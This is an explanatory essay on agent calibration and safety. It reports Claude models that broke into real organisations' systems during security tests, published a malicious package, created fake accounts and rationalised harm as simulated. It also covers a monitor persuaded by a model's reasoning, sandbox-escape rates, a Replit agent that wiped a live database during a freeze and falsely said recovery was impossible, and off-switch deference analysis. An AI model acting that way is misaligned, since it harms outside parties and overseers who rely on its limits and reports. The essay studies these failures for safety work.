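Most published figures on agents' calibration come from benchmarks, where every task has a known answer and nothing depends on the result. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 15 models, each run five times per task on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. The 165 questions in GAIA require searching the web, reading files or running code. In τ-bench, the agent handles bookings and refunds for simulated airline customers.

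After each task, the agent saw its full transcript and rated its confidence from 0 to 100, replying with only a number. If the software couldn't read the reply, it estimated confidence from the number of errors in the run. Because the agent gave its rating after the work, the study can't show whether an agent would have been unsure just before issuing a wrong refund.

Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, while discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but had stagnated or got worse on GAIA. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists 15 agents. The five that completed more than 60% of the tasks had an average ECE of 0.16 and an average AUROC of 0.70. The seven that completed less than 40% averaged 0.39 and 0.73. The most accurate agent completed 79% of the tasks but had the lowest AUROC, 0.57. Its Brier score was 0.20,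 and it would have got a better score, about 0.165, by stating 79% confidence every time. One agent had both a low ECE (0.03) and a high AUROC (0.80), so good calibration and good discrimination don't have to conflict.

For τ-bench, Princeton publishes a page per model. Three of them, *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, show the general improvement:

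| Model | Released | Tasks completed | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score of a constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 20.5% | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.620 | 0.163 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 60.3% | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.305 | 0.239 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 79.5% | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.156 | 0.163 |

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that developers' later training is getting better at tempering overconfidence. A simpler explanation for these three models is that their confidence hardly changed while their success rates rose closer to it. If an agent is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its success rate plus its ECE, which comes to about 88%, 88% and 91% for the three. Such an agent would become badly calibrated again on harder work. This explanation doesn't fit every model, since Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident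 on GAIA.

The AUROCs on τ-bench deserve some caution because only 26 tasks were usable, so GPT-5.5's failures amount to about five tasks. The paper also says that only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed even a modest ability to pick out the runs worth trusting on τ-bench, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.5's AUROC of 0.72.

The other 24 tasks had errors, such as wrong answer keys, that made agents look worse than they were. An agent that solves a task and says so confidently appears overconfident if the key is wrong. In an earlier round of results, Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reported an ECE of 0.19 and an AUROC of 0.75. *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)* reported an ECE of 0.32 and an AUROC of 0.62 for the same agent on all 50 tasks. Part of the difference may be real, because some of the faulty tasks were ambiguous and the agent should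 have been less sure of them. Still, a company whose audit labels are often wrong could spend months correcting overconfidence that isn't there.

Test answers can also leak. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes three ways in which agents could find GAIA's answers or learn which test they were taking, including websites that host copies of the answers. The researchers blocked these routes before the final results. An agent that has looked up the answer is right to be confident, but its confidence is not evidence of how it would do on a company's server.

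### One model, many configurations

Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues argue in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) that an evaluation should cover an agent's whole configuration. Their October study used four scientific tasks, such as estimating how far a galaxy's light has shifted towards red, and gave the agent access to published specialist models that it had to work out how to run. They varied the information the agent received, whether it wrote out and kept its reasoning, how strongly it was prompted to verify its answer, the time limit, and the size of the underlying model. They ran each of the resulting 432 configurations five times on every task.

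In 42% of cases, a configuration finished the task in some runs but not in others. Among serious attempts, 54% of the variation in scores was between runs of the same configuration. By the standard formula, a single run has a reliability of 0.46 (1 would be perfect), and the average of five runs has a reliability of 0.81. The researchers therefore recommend about five runs per configuration. Five runs are generally enough to compare average scores, but they provide almost no information about an error that happens once in 500 actions.

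In half of the verification settings, the agents also predicted their own scores, and on average they predicted too high. The gap between predicted and actual scores isn't comparable with an ECE, which compares probabilities with success rates. Having the agent write out its reasoning made virtually no difference to the gap, but the study didn't vary how much effort the model put into reasoning, so more effort might still help. The smallest model was the most overconfident. Giving the agent a full recipe for the task reduced the gap sharply, and so did a tool that scored its answer against the correct one, but asking it to verify its work did not. Few real agents will have such a tool, but a company can often supply a weaker one, such as a program that searches every configuration file for a folder's name.

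Measuring the model alone can be misleading. In one task, the underlying model answered 97% of a set of astronomy questions correctly by itself. As an agent, it used a weaker specialist model in 99.8% of runs and answered an average of 69% correctly.

### Evidence from agents in use

Data from real use are scarcer and mostly describe the agent's behaviour without showing whether it was right. The best available source is Anthropic's February 2026 study, which covers about a million actions by customers' agents and 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

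Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. This suggests that difficulty affects how often it asks. The pattern doesn't show that the agent asked at the right moments, as Anthropic acknowledges, or that it was calibrated. An agent that asked at random, but more often on long tasks, would produce the same pattern. To find out, somebody would have to check how many of a random sample of the moments when it didn't ask called for a question.

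| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To add missing technical context or correct it | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
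| To get approval before acting | 11% | They had changed their requirements | 5% |

Interruptions are easy to log, but at least a fifth of them had nothing to do with a mistake, so they can't all be counted as failures. An agent may also pause for reasons other than doubt about the facts, such as needing a password it doesn't have.

Only 0.8% of the actions by customers' agents appeared to be irreversible. That is reassuring about everyday use, but it makes auditing harder. A simple random sample of 1,000 actions would include about eight irreversible ones, and finding 1,500 irreversible actions would require sampling almost 190,000. An audit therefore has to sample severe actions at a higher rate.

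People also change how they use an agent as they gain experience. Newer users let Claude Code run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%. Experienced users seem to watch and step in instead of approving each action, although they may also be attempting harder tasks.

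A change in what people delegate can look like a change in the agent. If an agent succeeds on 95% of easy tasks and 70% of hard ones, and hard tasks go from a tenth of the work to half, its overall success rate falls from 92.5% to 82.5% even though the agent hasn't changed. The rate rises when users learn which jobs the agent gets wrong and stop assigning them. The company can tell the two kinds of change apart by reporting a success rate for each type of task, or by recalculating the overall rate with a fixed mix of tasks. It can also rerun the same small set of test tasks every week.

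### Measuring again after a change

A record of 1,500 clean deletions describes the agent as it was when it made them, and new instructions can be enough to change the result. When Rabanser and colleagues reworded GAIA's questions with typos and abbreviations but kept their meaning, one agent that had completed 47% of the tasks lost nearly a third of its successes.

Small declines take many cases to detect. To have an 80% chance of noticing that an agent's success rate has fallen from 95% to 90%, a company needs about 435 checked cases from each version. It can usually check fewer if both versions work through the same past cases on a copy of the server, because then only the cases where they differ need close checking. The company also needs to retest the old correction to the agent's confidence. Until the new version has its own record, it should go back to asking before every irreversible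 deletion.

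## Investigating unsafe actions that followed from misjudged evidence

When an agent causes harm, its owner usually has a log of everything it read, wrote and did, but may not be able to tell from the log why it acted that way. Suppose an agent reads the configuration file that names the folder backup_old and deletes the folder anyway. Any of three failures could have caused this, and an investigator can often tell them apart by rerunning the agent with one thing changed.

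| Failure | How it leads to the deletion | What a rerun would show |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weighting | The agent relies on the old note and gives the configuration file no weight | Shown the file by itself, the agent says that a program uses the folder |
| False certainty | The agent is 99.9% sure when its evidence supports 50% | Its confidence is much higher than the evidence supports, or rises without new evidence |
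| Willingness to risk harm | The agent deletes at 90%, although the stakes call for 99% | Evidence that the folder may be in use changes what the agent says but not what it does |

The failures can also occur together, as they seem to have done in the best-documented case so far.

### Four break-ins during security tests

In July 2026, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In August, it found a fourth incident in runs that the first search had missed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), published in September, investigates why the models acted as they did.

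All four incidents began as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice target and retrieve a piece of secret text. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. No prompt specified which systems were off limits. The safeguards that normally block hacking were switched off, as is usual in such tests.

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen real systems installed it, probably all run by security companies that examine new packages. The model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a company's database.
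- An unreleased research model lost its practice target when the machine shut down on schedule. It went looking for the target and broke into an unrelated system.
- Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional one in its exercise, which had nearly the same name. It downloaded users' data and deleted records.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. It then broke into another organisation's machine. Anthropic has studied this incident in less depth.

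Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. It spent most of its run trying to get an account that would let it publish the package, and in its reasoning it repeatedly called the internet it was using a simulation.

### The same evidence, in and out of context

To find out whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence at all, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool output from the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so in only three cases, or about 1%. It described 72% of the outputs as part of the simulation and ignored the question for the other 27%. (Three cases are 1% of roughly 270 actions, but the run had 1,881, so these percentages probably cover only part of it.)

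The comparison is slightly unfair because the copies had to answer the question and the original model didn't. But even among the outputs for which the original gave a definite answer, it classified only about 1.5% as real.

A stronger objection is that the original had good reason to expect a simulation, since it had been told in the prompt that it had no internet access. Suppose that justified odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and that each output was twice as likely to appear if the system was real. Ten independent outputs would multiply the odds on a real system by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, making the two possibilities about equally likely, and the run produced far more than ten.

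The outputs were not independent. A perfect copy of the internet would produce the same outputs as the real one, so realistic detail could not be evidence against such a copy. Mythos 5 came close to proposing one when it wrote of "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". But few people would build such a copy for one exercise, so the model should have given the idea a very low probability from the start. It also never tested the idea systematically.

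Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a model that reasoned badly from some of its evidence. The model took the 2026 date on the systems as proof that someone had staged them, but a real system would have shown the same date. When security scanners installed its package, the model decided that they were scripted characters in the exercise.

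The agent sometimes read the evidence correctly. At action 81, it wrote that PyPI's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". At action 82, it noted that uploading to the real PyPI would be an attack and not acceptable, then concluded that it was probably in a simulation.

### Asking the model during the run

Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Just after the model committed to publishing the package, around action 70, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers. That figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the package was published, around action 1,400. The evidence hadn't weakened over that time, but the model had invested more in its plan.

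The figure jumped to about 40% after the second *compaction*, in which the software replaces the transcript with a summary so that the model can keep working. Nothing outside had changed then either. The first compaction had the opposite effect, so summarising doesn't reliably make a model more honest or careful.

The wording of the question also affected how often the model admitted possible harm. It did so in 13% of answers when asked normally and 27% when told its answer was a private note that operators wouldn't read. It admitted harm slightly less often just after a dangerous action than at other times (13% against 17%), but this difference is too small to support a firm conclusion.

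When the model admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic asked it why it was continuing. In 56% of cases, it withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or reduced its actions in only 7% of cases.

In one exchange, the model estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When asked why it was proceeding, it called the 5% a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less. The question contained no new evidence about the target, so the model seems to have become more certain because it needed a justification.

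Even the original 5% chance that the target was real was too high to justify the plan. By the action-threshold rule, a 5% chance is acceptable only if attacking a real target does less than 19 times as much harm as completing the exercise does good. Breaking into a stranger's system is surely worse than that. Lowering the estimate to between 1% and 2% raises the limit to between 49 and 99 times the benefit, which makes the same plan look much more reasonable.

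The model made one fair point, that its next step was only to register an account. It also promised to stop if it met identity checks that looked genuine. But in the actual run, it responded to demands for a phone number by looking for ways to get one.

### Evidence that changed the words but not the actions

Questioning a model reveals only its answers, so Anthropic also edited the evidence in the transcript and reran the model from chosen points, a method it calls *resampling*.

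The researchers restarted Mythos 5 at two points, one before it had done anything harmful and one as it was about to commit to the PyPI plan. When they added signs of a real system at the second point, such as genuine certificate details, the share of runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It continued with actions outside its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it) about 45% of the time, regardless of the evidence. In one run it wrote that PyPI looked real, or was "a very complete simulation", and went ahead anyway.

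The 45% rate could easily have fallen but didn't, which is fairly good evidence that signs of a real system had little salience for the model's actions.

When Anthropic added a line explicitly stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by the original route. In 22% of these runs, however, it started looking for a simulated way to upload it. Mythos 5 needed to be nearly certain that the host was real before it would stop, whereas a cautious agent would have stopped while still unsure.

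The researchers then tried adding a reminder to the user's turn that only the systems named in the task were in scope.

| Turns between the reminder and the action | Runs in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Over half of the reminder's effect disappeared within three of the model's turns, and Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely. A warning at the start of a many-hour run may therefore do little by the end. Software that repeats the limits just before each consequential action should work better, though the model ignored even a fresh reminder in a tenth of the runs.

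### A second incident with the same model

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a separate incident with Mythos 5 in July. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, which was normal for its tests at the time. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the test that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into a real person's software project and created fake accounts to pressure them.

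Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran this incident with edits to the summary the model was working from. Each edit suggested or stated that the project's maintainer was a real person, or that the internet was real. After about four edits, when asked, the model said more often than not that attacking would be harmful and out of scope. Even after 16 edits, it still attacked in every run. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped the attack in all but 3 of 25 runs.

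This supports Anthropic's finding that the model's actions can be inconsistent with its statements. It also shows that an explicit prohibition can fail to stop the model, at least when the prohibition appears in the model's own notes rather than in a user message.

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the model's stated reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, the model concluded that an AI agent ran the project because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude. A human programmer who uses Claude would have the same file, so the file's likelihood ratio is close to 1. All the clearly invalid arguments they found pointed towards a simulation. Ordinary mistakes would have pointed both ways, so the researchers suspect *motivated reasoning*, in which the wish to finish a task influences how a model interprets the evidence.

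### Looking inside the model

Anthropic also examined Mythos 5's activations for doubts that the model hadn't expressed. One tool, a natural language autoencoder, turns activations into a short written description. Of the 234 actions in which the model called its surroundings simulated, 44 (19%) came with a description indicating that the surroundings were real. A second tool compares activations with those that typically precede particular words. It detected signs of words like "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions when the model was describing a simulation, against 8.2% in comparable text.

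Anthropic calls this evidence weak, and that seems right. The first tool can produce fabricated details, and writing an argument for continuing may itself produce activations that look like rationalisation. These results give some reason to doubt that the model's stated certainty was genuine, but they don't establish that it knew the truth.

### A monitor persuaded by the reasoning

Anthropic uses another Claude model to monitor finished transcripts for sabotage and unusual recklessness. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident, because Mythos 5's reasoning convinced the monitor that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

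Removing the reasoning isn't always better. The monitor caught the internal research model only because that model's comments identified the harm it was doing. Without them, the transcript didn't clearly show that anyone was being harmed. It may be safest to run such a monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and have a person review anything flagged in either run.

Other defences would have done better. A newer monitor that blocks attempts to leave the sandbox reliably caught the behaviour. The classifier in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's, possibly because that run looked like an ordinary exercise.

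### Opus 4.7 assumed that it had permission

Opus 4.7 recognised that it had found a real company. When Anthropic paused the attack and asked, the model answered 89% of the time that the company was real. It also answered 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the system. Its reasons were that it could reach the system from the exercise and that the name matched.

Neither is good evidence of permission. When Anthropic asked who had given permission, the model acknowledged every time that its actions were not permitted. But unprompted, it reasoned about ownership or authorisation in only 1.5% of reruns.

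Adding a registration record that showed an established business made no real difference, since the model had already identified the company as real. It touched the system in 67% of runs with the record and 69% without it. A banner prohibiting access cut this to 23%, nearly all of it only reading, and a direct note from the operator stopped it completely. The model did give weight to a lack of permission once it was told, so its failure was quite different from that of Mythos 5.

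The agent was also willing to take a large risk. When asked what the system was, it gave an average probability of 25% that the system belonged to a real company unconnected to the exercise. Under the threshold rule, a 75% chance of permission justifies the attack only if the harm of attacking an unrelated company is less than three times the benefit of completing the exercise.

### The internal model tested its surroundings and misread the results

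The internal research model was more careful at first. After its target disappeared, it spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet it could reach was real, but wrongly concluded that it was in a complete replica.

The evidence was mixed. For example, one reply came back implausibly fast, but the security certificates were genuine. A separate copy of the model, judging the evidence piece by piece, classed 66% of it as signs of a real system, whereas the model had put that figure at 31% during the run. When Anthropic replayed the deliberation, the model mistakenly concluded in 75% of the replays that it was in a simulation.

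Much later, the model recognised the name of a real company and stopped attacking it. But when Anthropic replayed the moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If each stretch of ten actions were an independent chance to stop, the model would have a 68% chance of stopping within 200 actions. If the same factors kept it going from one stretch to the next, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

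In the most useful experiment, Anthropic told the model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model then gave up every time within four turns of finding its target gone. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon its task eight times with a command that didn't work. Both cases suggest that an agent needs an acceptable way to report that a task is impossible, and that testers should check that the reporting method works.

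### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In its July post, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models' alignment (a harness is the software that runs a model). It said the models had attacked real systems because they believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems were part of a simulation. Anthropic based this explanation mainly on what the models had written in their reasoning.

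By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The September assessment said Anthropic should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. The isolation test showed that Mythos 5 could read the evidence correctly, and the resampling showed that its actions barely depended on the belief supposed to explain them.

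The July post had also noted that only the newest of the three models stopped on its own, and described this as consistent with more advanced models behaving better. Given the 5.5% figure, the newest model's stopping looks mostly like luck.

The test setup was still partly at fault. A false statement that there is no internet access gives the model a reason to explain away every sign of the internet. Anthropic now tells its testing partners to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, because an instruction still applies if the machine is misconfigured.

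Anthropic found no single cause in the models' training. One possibility is that models spend much of their training in simulated environments, where concluding "this is a simulation" is correct, so they learn to assume it whenever they are unsure.

A decision about training probably contributed too. Anthropic had made two versions of Mythos 5, one trained partly on impossible tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure. It released the other, which employees found more usable and which scored only slightly worse on alignment tests. Anthropic now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on more of these tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

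### How far to trust the methods

Every method in the assessment has a weakness. A model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced it, and the model's answers depend on how questions are worded. Resampled runs begin inside a transcript that already contains bad behaviour, which the model may simply continue. In the longer resampled runs, another Claude model generates the tool outputs. Language models also did most of the grading. Anthropic therefore trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single rate.

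Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That is a little odd, since the same kind of evidence misled Anthropic in July. The resampling results seem more persuasive, especially since AISI used its own edits in a different incident and found a similar gap between words and actions.

Anthropic was also investigating its own product, although it has published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can check its work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate all four incidents with access to transcripts and staff, and AISI is giving it the records of the UK incident. METR doesn't appear to have published findings from either investigation yet. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed a separate document for METR, using only the document itself (*Review of the "Misalignment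 in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

METR had seen a milder form of the problem before Mythos 5 came out. In a short evaluation published in June, METR (2026) reported that the model made poor choices about which information to prioritise on an open-ended research task.

### Whether newer models still do it

Anthropic and AISI each simulated these situations and tested several models in them. Anthropic counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system, and separately counted attempts to escape a sandbox during ordinary technical work. The AISI column shows how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

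| Model | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Attempted sandbox escape (Anthropic) | Attempted delivery of malicious code (AISI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | 0% |
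| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 32% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are clearly better than Mythos 5, but on the first measure they are no better than the older Opus 4.7. The improvement in sandbox escapes is more convincing. Anthropic's rates in the first column are probably higher than AISI's partly because they cover more kinds of action.

The low AISI figures may also overstate the improvement. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test, whereas the newer Claude models suspected this much more often. Some of those models may have behaved well because they recognised the test.

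In Anthropic's version, the newer models did serious harm only after saying, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated, which makes the harm hard to interpret. In 89% of AISI's runs, GPT-6 Astra said that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% is also hard to interpret. But Mythos 5 said much the same about the real internet, so AISI advises testers to treat harmful actions as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

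When Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 held back in AISI's runs, their stated reason was usually that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. For Mythos 5 and GPT-5.5, it was usually a practical obstacle, so GPT-5.5's rate of zero may not last if the obstacles disappear.

### The Uber test car that discarded its history

Automated systems made related mistakes before language models existed. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its investigation in 2019.

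The car's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It first classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she was going. Someone who has just crossed two lanes will probably cross the third, but without those positions the software could not infer her direction, so it kept predicting that she would stay where she was or move along a lane like traffic.

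The clearest failure here is that the software gave too much weight to the newest label and none to several seconds of steady movement. It also showed false certainty by treating a missing history as evidence that the object wasn't moving. The repeated changes of label were a sign that its classification was uncertain, and it could have slowed down for that reason alone.

The people who designed and ran the system were willing to risk harm. The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second in such cases, to prevent emergency stops for false alarms, and relied on the human operator to step in. By a rough calculation, immediate braking at the system's maximum would not have stopped the car in time, but would have cut its speed at impact from 39 miles per hour to less than 20.

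The operator was looking at her phone, and the NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. Keeping the tracked history would have corrected how the system weighted the evidence, but the one-second delay and the operator's inattention would have remained.

### A coding agent that deleted a database during a freeze

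In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's agent, which writes software from plain-language instructions. He had declared a freeze, so the agent was supposed to change nothing without his permission. The agent then ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Lemkin posted screenshots of the conversation as it happened.

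The agent later wrote that it had seen empty results from the database and "panicked". If that is accurate, it gave an ambiguous observation more weight than an explicit instruction. An empty result can have several causes, and none of them justifies a destructive command. But this is only the agent's own account, the kind of evidence that misled Anthropic in July.

The agent's false certainty is easier to establish because it came after the deletion and Lemkin could check it. The agent told him that restoring the database was impossible, but he tried anyway and the restore worked. Had he believed the agent, the loss could have become permanent.

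Running an irreversible command during a freeze also looks like a willingness to risk harm, but the agent may have lost track of the freeze and so given it too little weight. The screenshots aren't enough to tell which happened. Someone with the full transcript could rerun the agent from just before the command, with the freeze repeated in the latest message. If the agent then stopped, the original instruction had probably lost its influence by that point in the run. If it acknowledged the freeze and ran the command anyway, repeating the instruction would not be enough.

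Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company was separating development databases from live ones. Separating them prevents the same damage whichever failure caused it, because an agent working on the application can no longer reach the live data.

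## Judging whether a calibrated agent is a safe one

The main reason to treat calibration as a safety property is that caution, requests for help and human review all depend on detecting doubt. An agent that is wrongly certain that nothing uses backup_old won't slow down, ask the head of accounts or send the deletion for review. The main argument against this view is that an agent can see a risk and take it anyway, as Mythos 5 usually did after admitting that its target might be real.

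### Doubt as a sign of unfamiliar conditions

*AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* (Plaut) argues that many safety failures are wrong behaviour in unfamiliar conditions. A developer presumably wouldn't release a system that behaved badly in training, so if it behaves badly later, its situation has probably changed, which is known as *distribution shift*. For example, networks trained to detect pneumonia on one hospital's X-rays did worse on X-rays from other hospitals.

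More training can't fully solve this, because a new situation can be ambiguous. Suppose a robot learns to make coffee on an empty counter and later finds a vase there. Nothing in its training shows whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral. People can't watch every agent constantly, and an AI supervisor could fail in the same unfamiliar conditions. Plaut therefore wants agents to recognise unfamiliar situations, ask for help, and do something safe until help arrives, which may mean doing nothing.

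Agents have difficulty recognising unfamiliar situations even in a video game. In CoinRun, the agent should collect a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. The trained agent collected it about 95% of the time. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent skilfully dodged the enemies but ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand wall. Plaut and several collaborators then let the agent hand control to a mentor whenever a detector signalled something unusual. The more sophisticated detectors did no better than asking for help at random. Under one of the two best methods, the agent asked whenever it gave no action a high probability. Under the other, it asked with a fixed chance at every time step, so help became more likely the longer a level took. This second method works only because running to the wall does no harm, whereas an agent that was deleting the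 wrong files would have finished before help came.

Caution can help even without a good detector. In a project that Plaut supervised, Bonagiri and colleagues told language-model agents that they could quit, and should quit if they couldn't rule out bad consequences. Safety rose by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by 0.03.

The argument doesn't cover every failure. Testers may have missed a fault in training or decided to accept it, and several agents can cause harm together even if each is safe alone. A misaligned agent, meaning one with goals its developers didn't intend, could also misreport its doubt to avoid supervision. Plaut accepts this last point but replies that the method is for training agents, not for catching misaligned ones. The aim is to make the agent unsure of its true objective, which gives it a reason to ask.

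### Why an unsure agent gains from an off switch

That reason comes from a simple game in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). A robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, so that a person can switch it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain what that is.

Suppose the robot gives a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Being off is worth 0. If the person always judges correctly, the options are worth:

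- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with any real doubt about whether its action is good gains by waiting for a person to allow or stop it, provided the person judges perfectly. Waiting is better because the person stops the action only when it would do harm.

People don't judge perfectly. Let *e* be the share of cases in which the person decides wrongly, and *p* the robot's probability that the action is good, where *p* is at least one half. Waiting is now worth 10*p* − 10*e*, and acting is worth 20*p* − 10. Waiting is better when

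*e* < 1 − *p*

With these payoffs, the robot has a reason to let a person stop it only if it expects the person to be wrong less often than it would be. If it is 60% confident, it should defer to anyone who is wrong less than 40% of the time, but at 99% confidence, only to someone who is wrong less than 1% of the time. If it is certain, it has no incentive to defer to a person it expects to make even one mistake. Sometimes that is the right result. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

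Overconfidence therefore makes an agent harder to stop. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that its action is good when it should be 60% sure, and the person is wrong 10% of the time. The robot acts at once and gets an average payoff of 2, when waiting for the person would have got 5. The robot's estimate of how often people err matters too. A robot that is correctly 60% sure about its action will still act at once if it wrongly believes that people err half the time.

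*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot with too much uncertainty will keep deferring and be too inefficient to be useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most valuable to the person when its uncertainty was exactly what Bayes' rule implied. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

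The model also assumes that the robot can learn what the person wants only from the person's decision. With another source of information, the robot might disable its switch, find out what the person wants and then decide for itself. The proof also requires the robot to want what is best for the person, which current training can't guarantee.

### A guard that predicts but has no goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate system, called Scientist AI, that makes predictions and pursues no goals, to avoid relying on an agent's own goals for safety. One part generates theories that could explain the available data and gives each a probability. The other part answers questions by averaging over the theories. To guard an agent, the system would list the plausible readings of a safety rule, estimate the chance that a proposed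 action breaks at least one of them, and block the action if that chance is above a threshold.

Averaging across explanations matters because ordinary training can lead a model to commit to one explanation when another fits just as well. Suppose two theories fit everything known about backup_old equally well, but deleting it is harmless under the first and has a 90% chance of causing harm under the second. The average risk is 45%, which is far too high to go ahead, but a model that had settled on the first theory would estimate no risk.

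The proposal faces large obstacles. Researchers have so far used these methods only for short theories in particular fields. The guard must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent may find a way around it. Bengio and colleagues say more research is needed to establish whether a guard would work against an agent that hides its goals. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical case for the system's safety in July, but in November Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the system as under construction. Bengio, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, says that such a system might withhold knowledge but wouldn't lie, so people could trust it when it is highly confident. His claim is about the design, and nobody can yet check it against a finished system.

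### Ways a calibrated agent can still do harm

Calibration is an average over many cases, so an agent can be calibrated overall and still be overconfident about irreversible deletions. Even an agent that always gives the same forecast is calibrated if that forecast matches the overall success rate. Measuring severe cases separately helps, but only for the groups that somebody has thought to separate. Attackers don't pick cases at random, so if an agent is wrong in 1% of the cases where it is 99% sure, an attacker who finds one of those errors can exploit it repeatedly.

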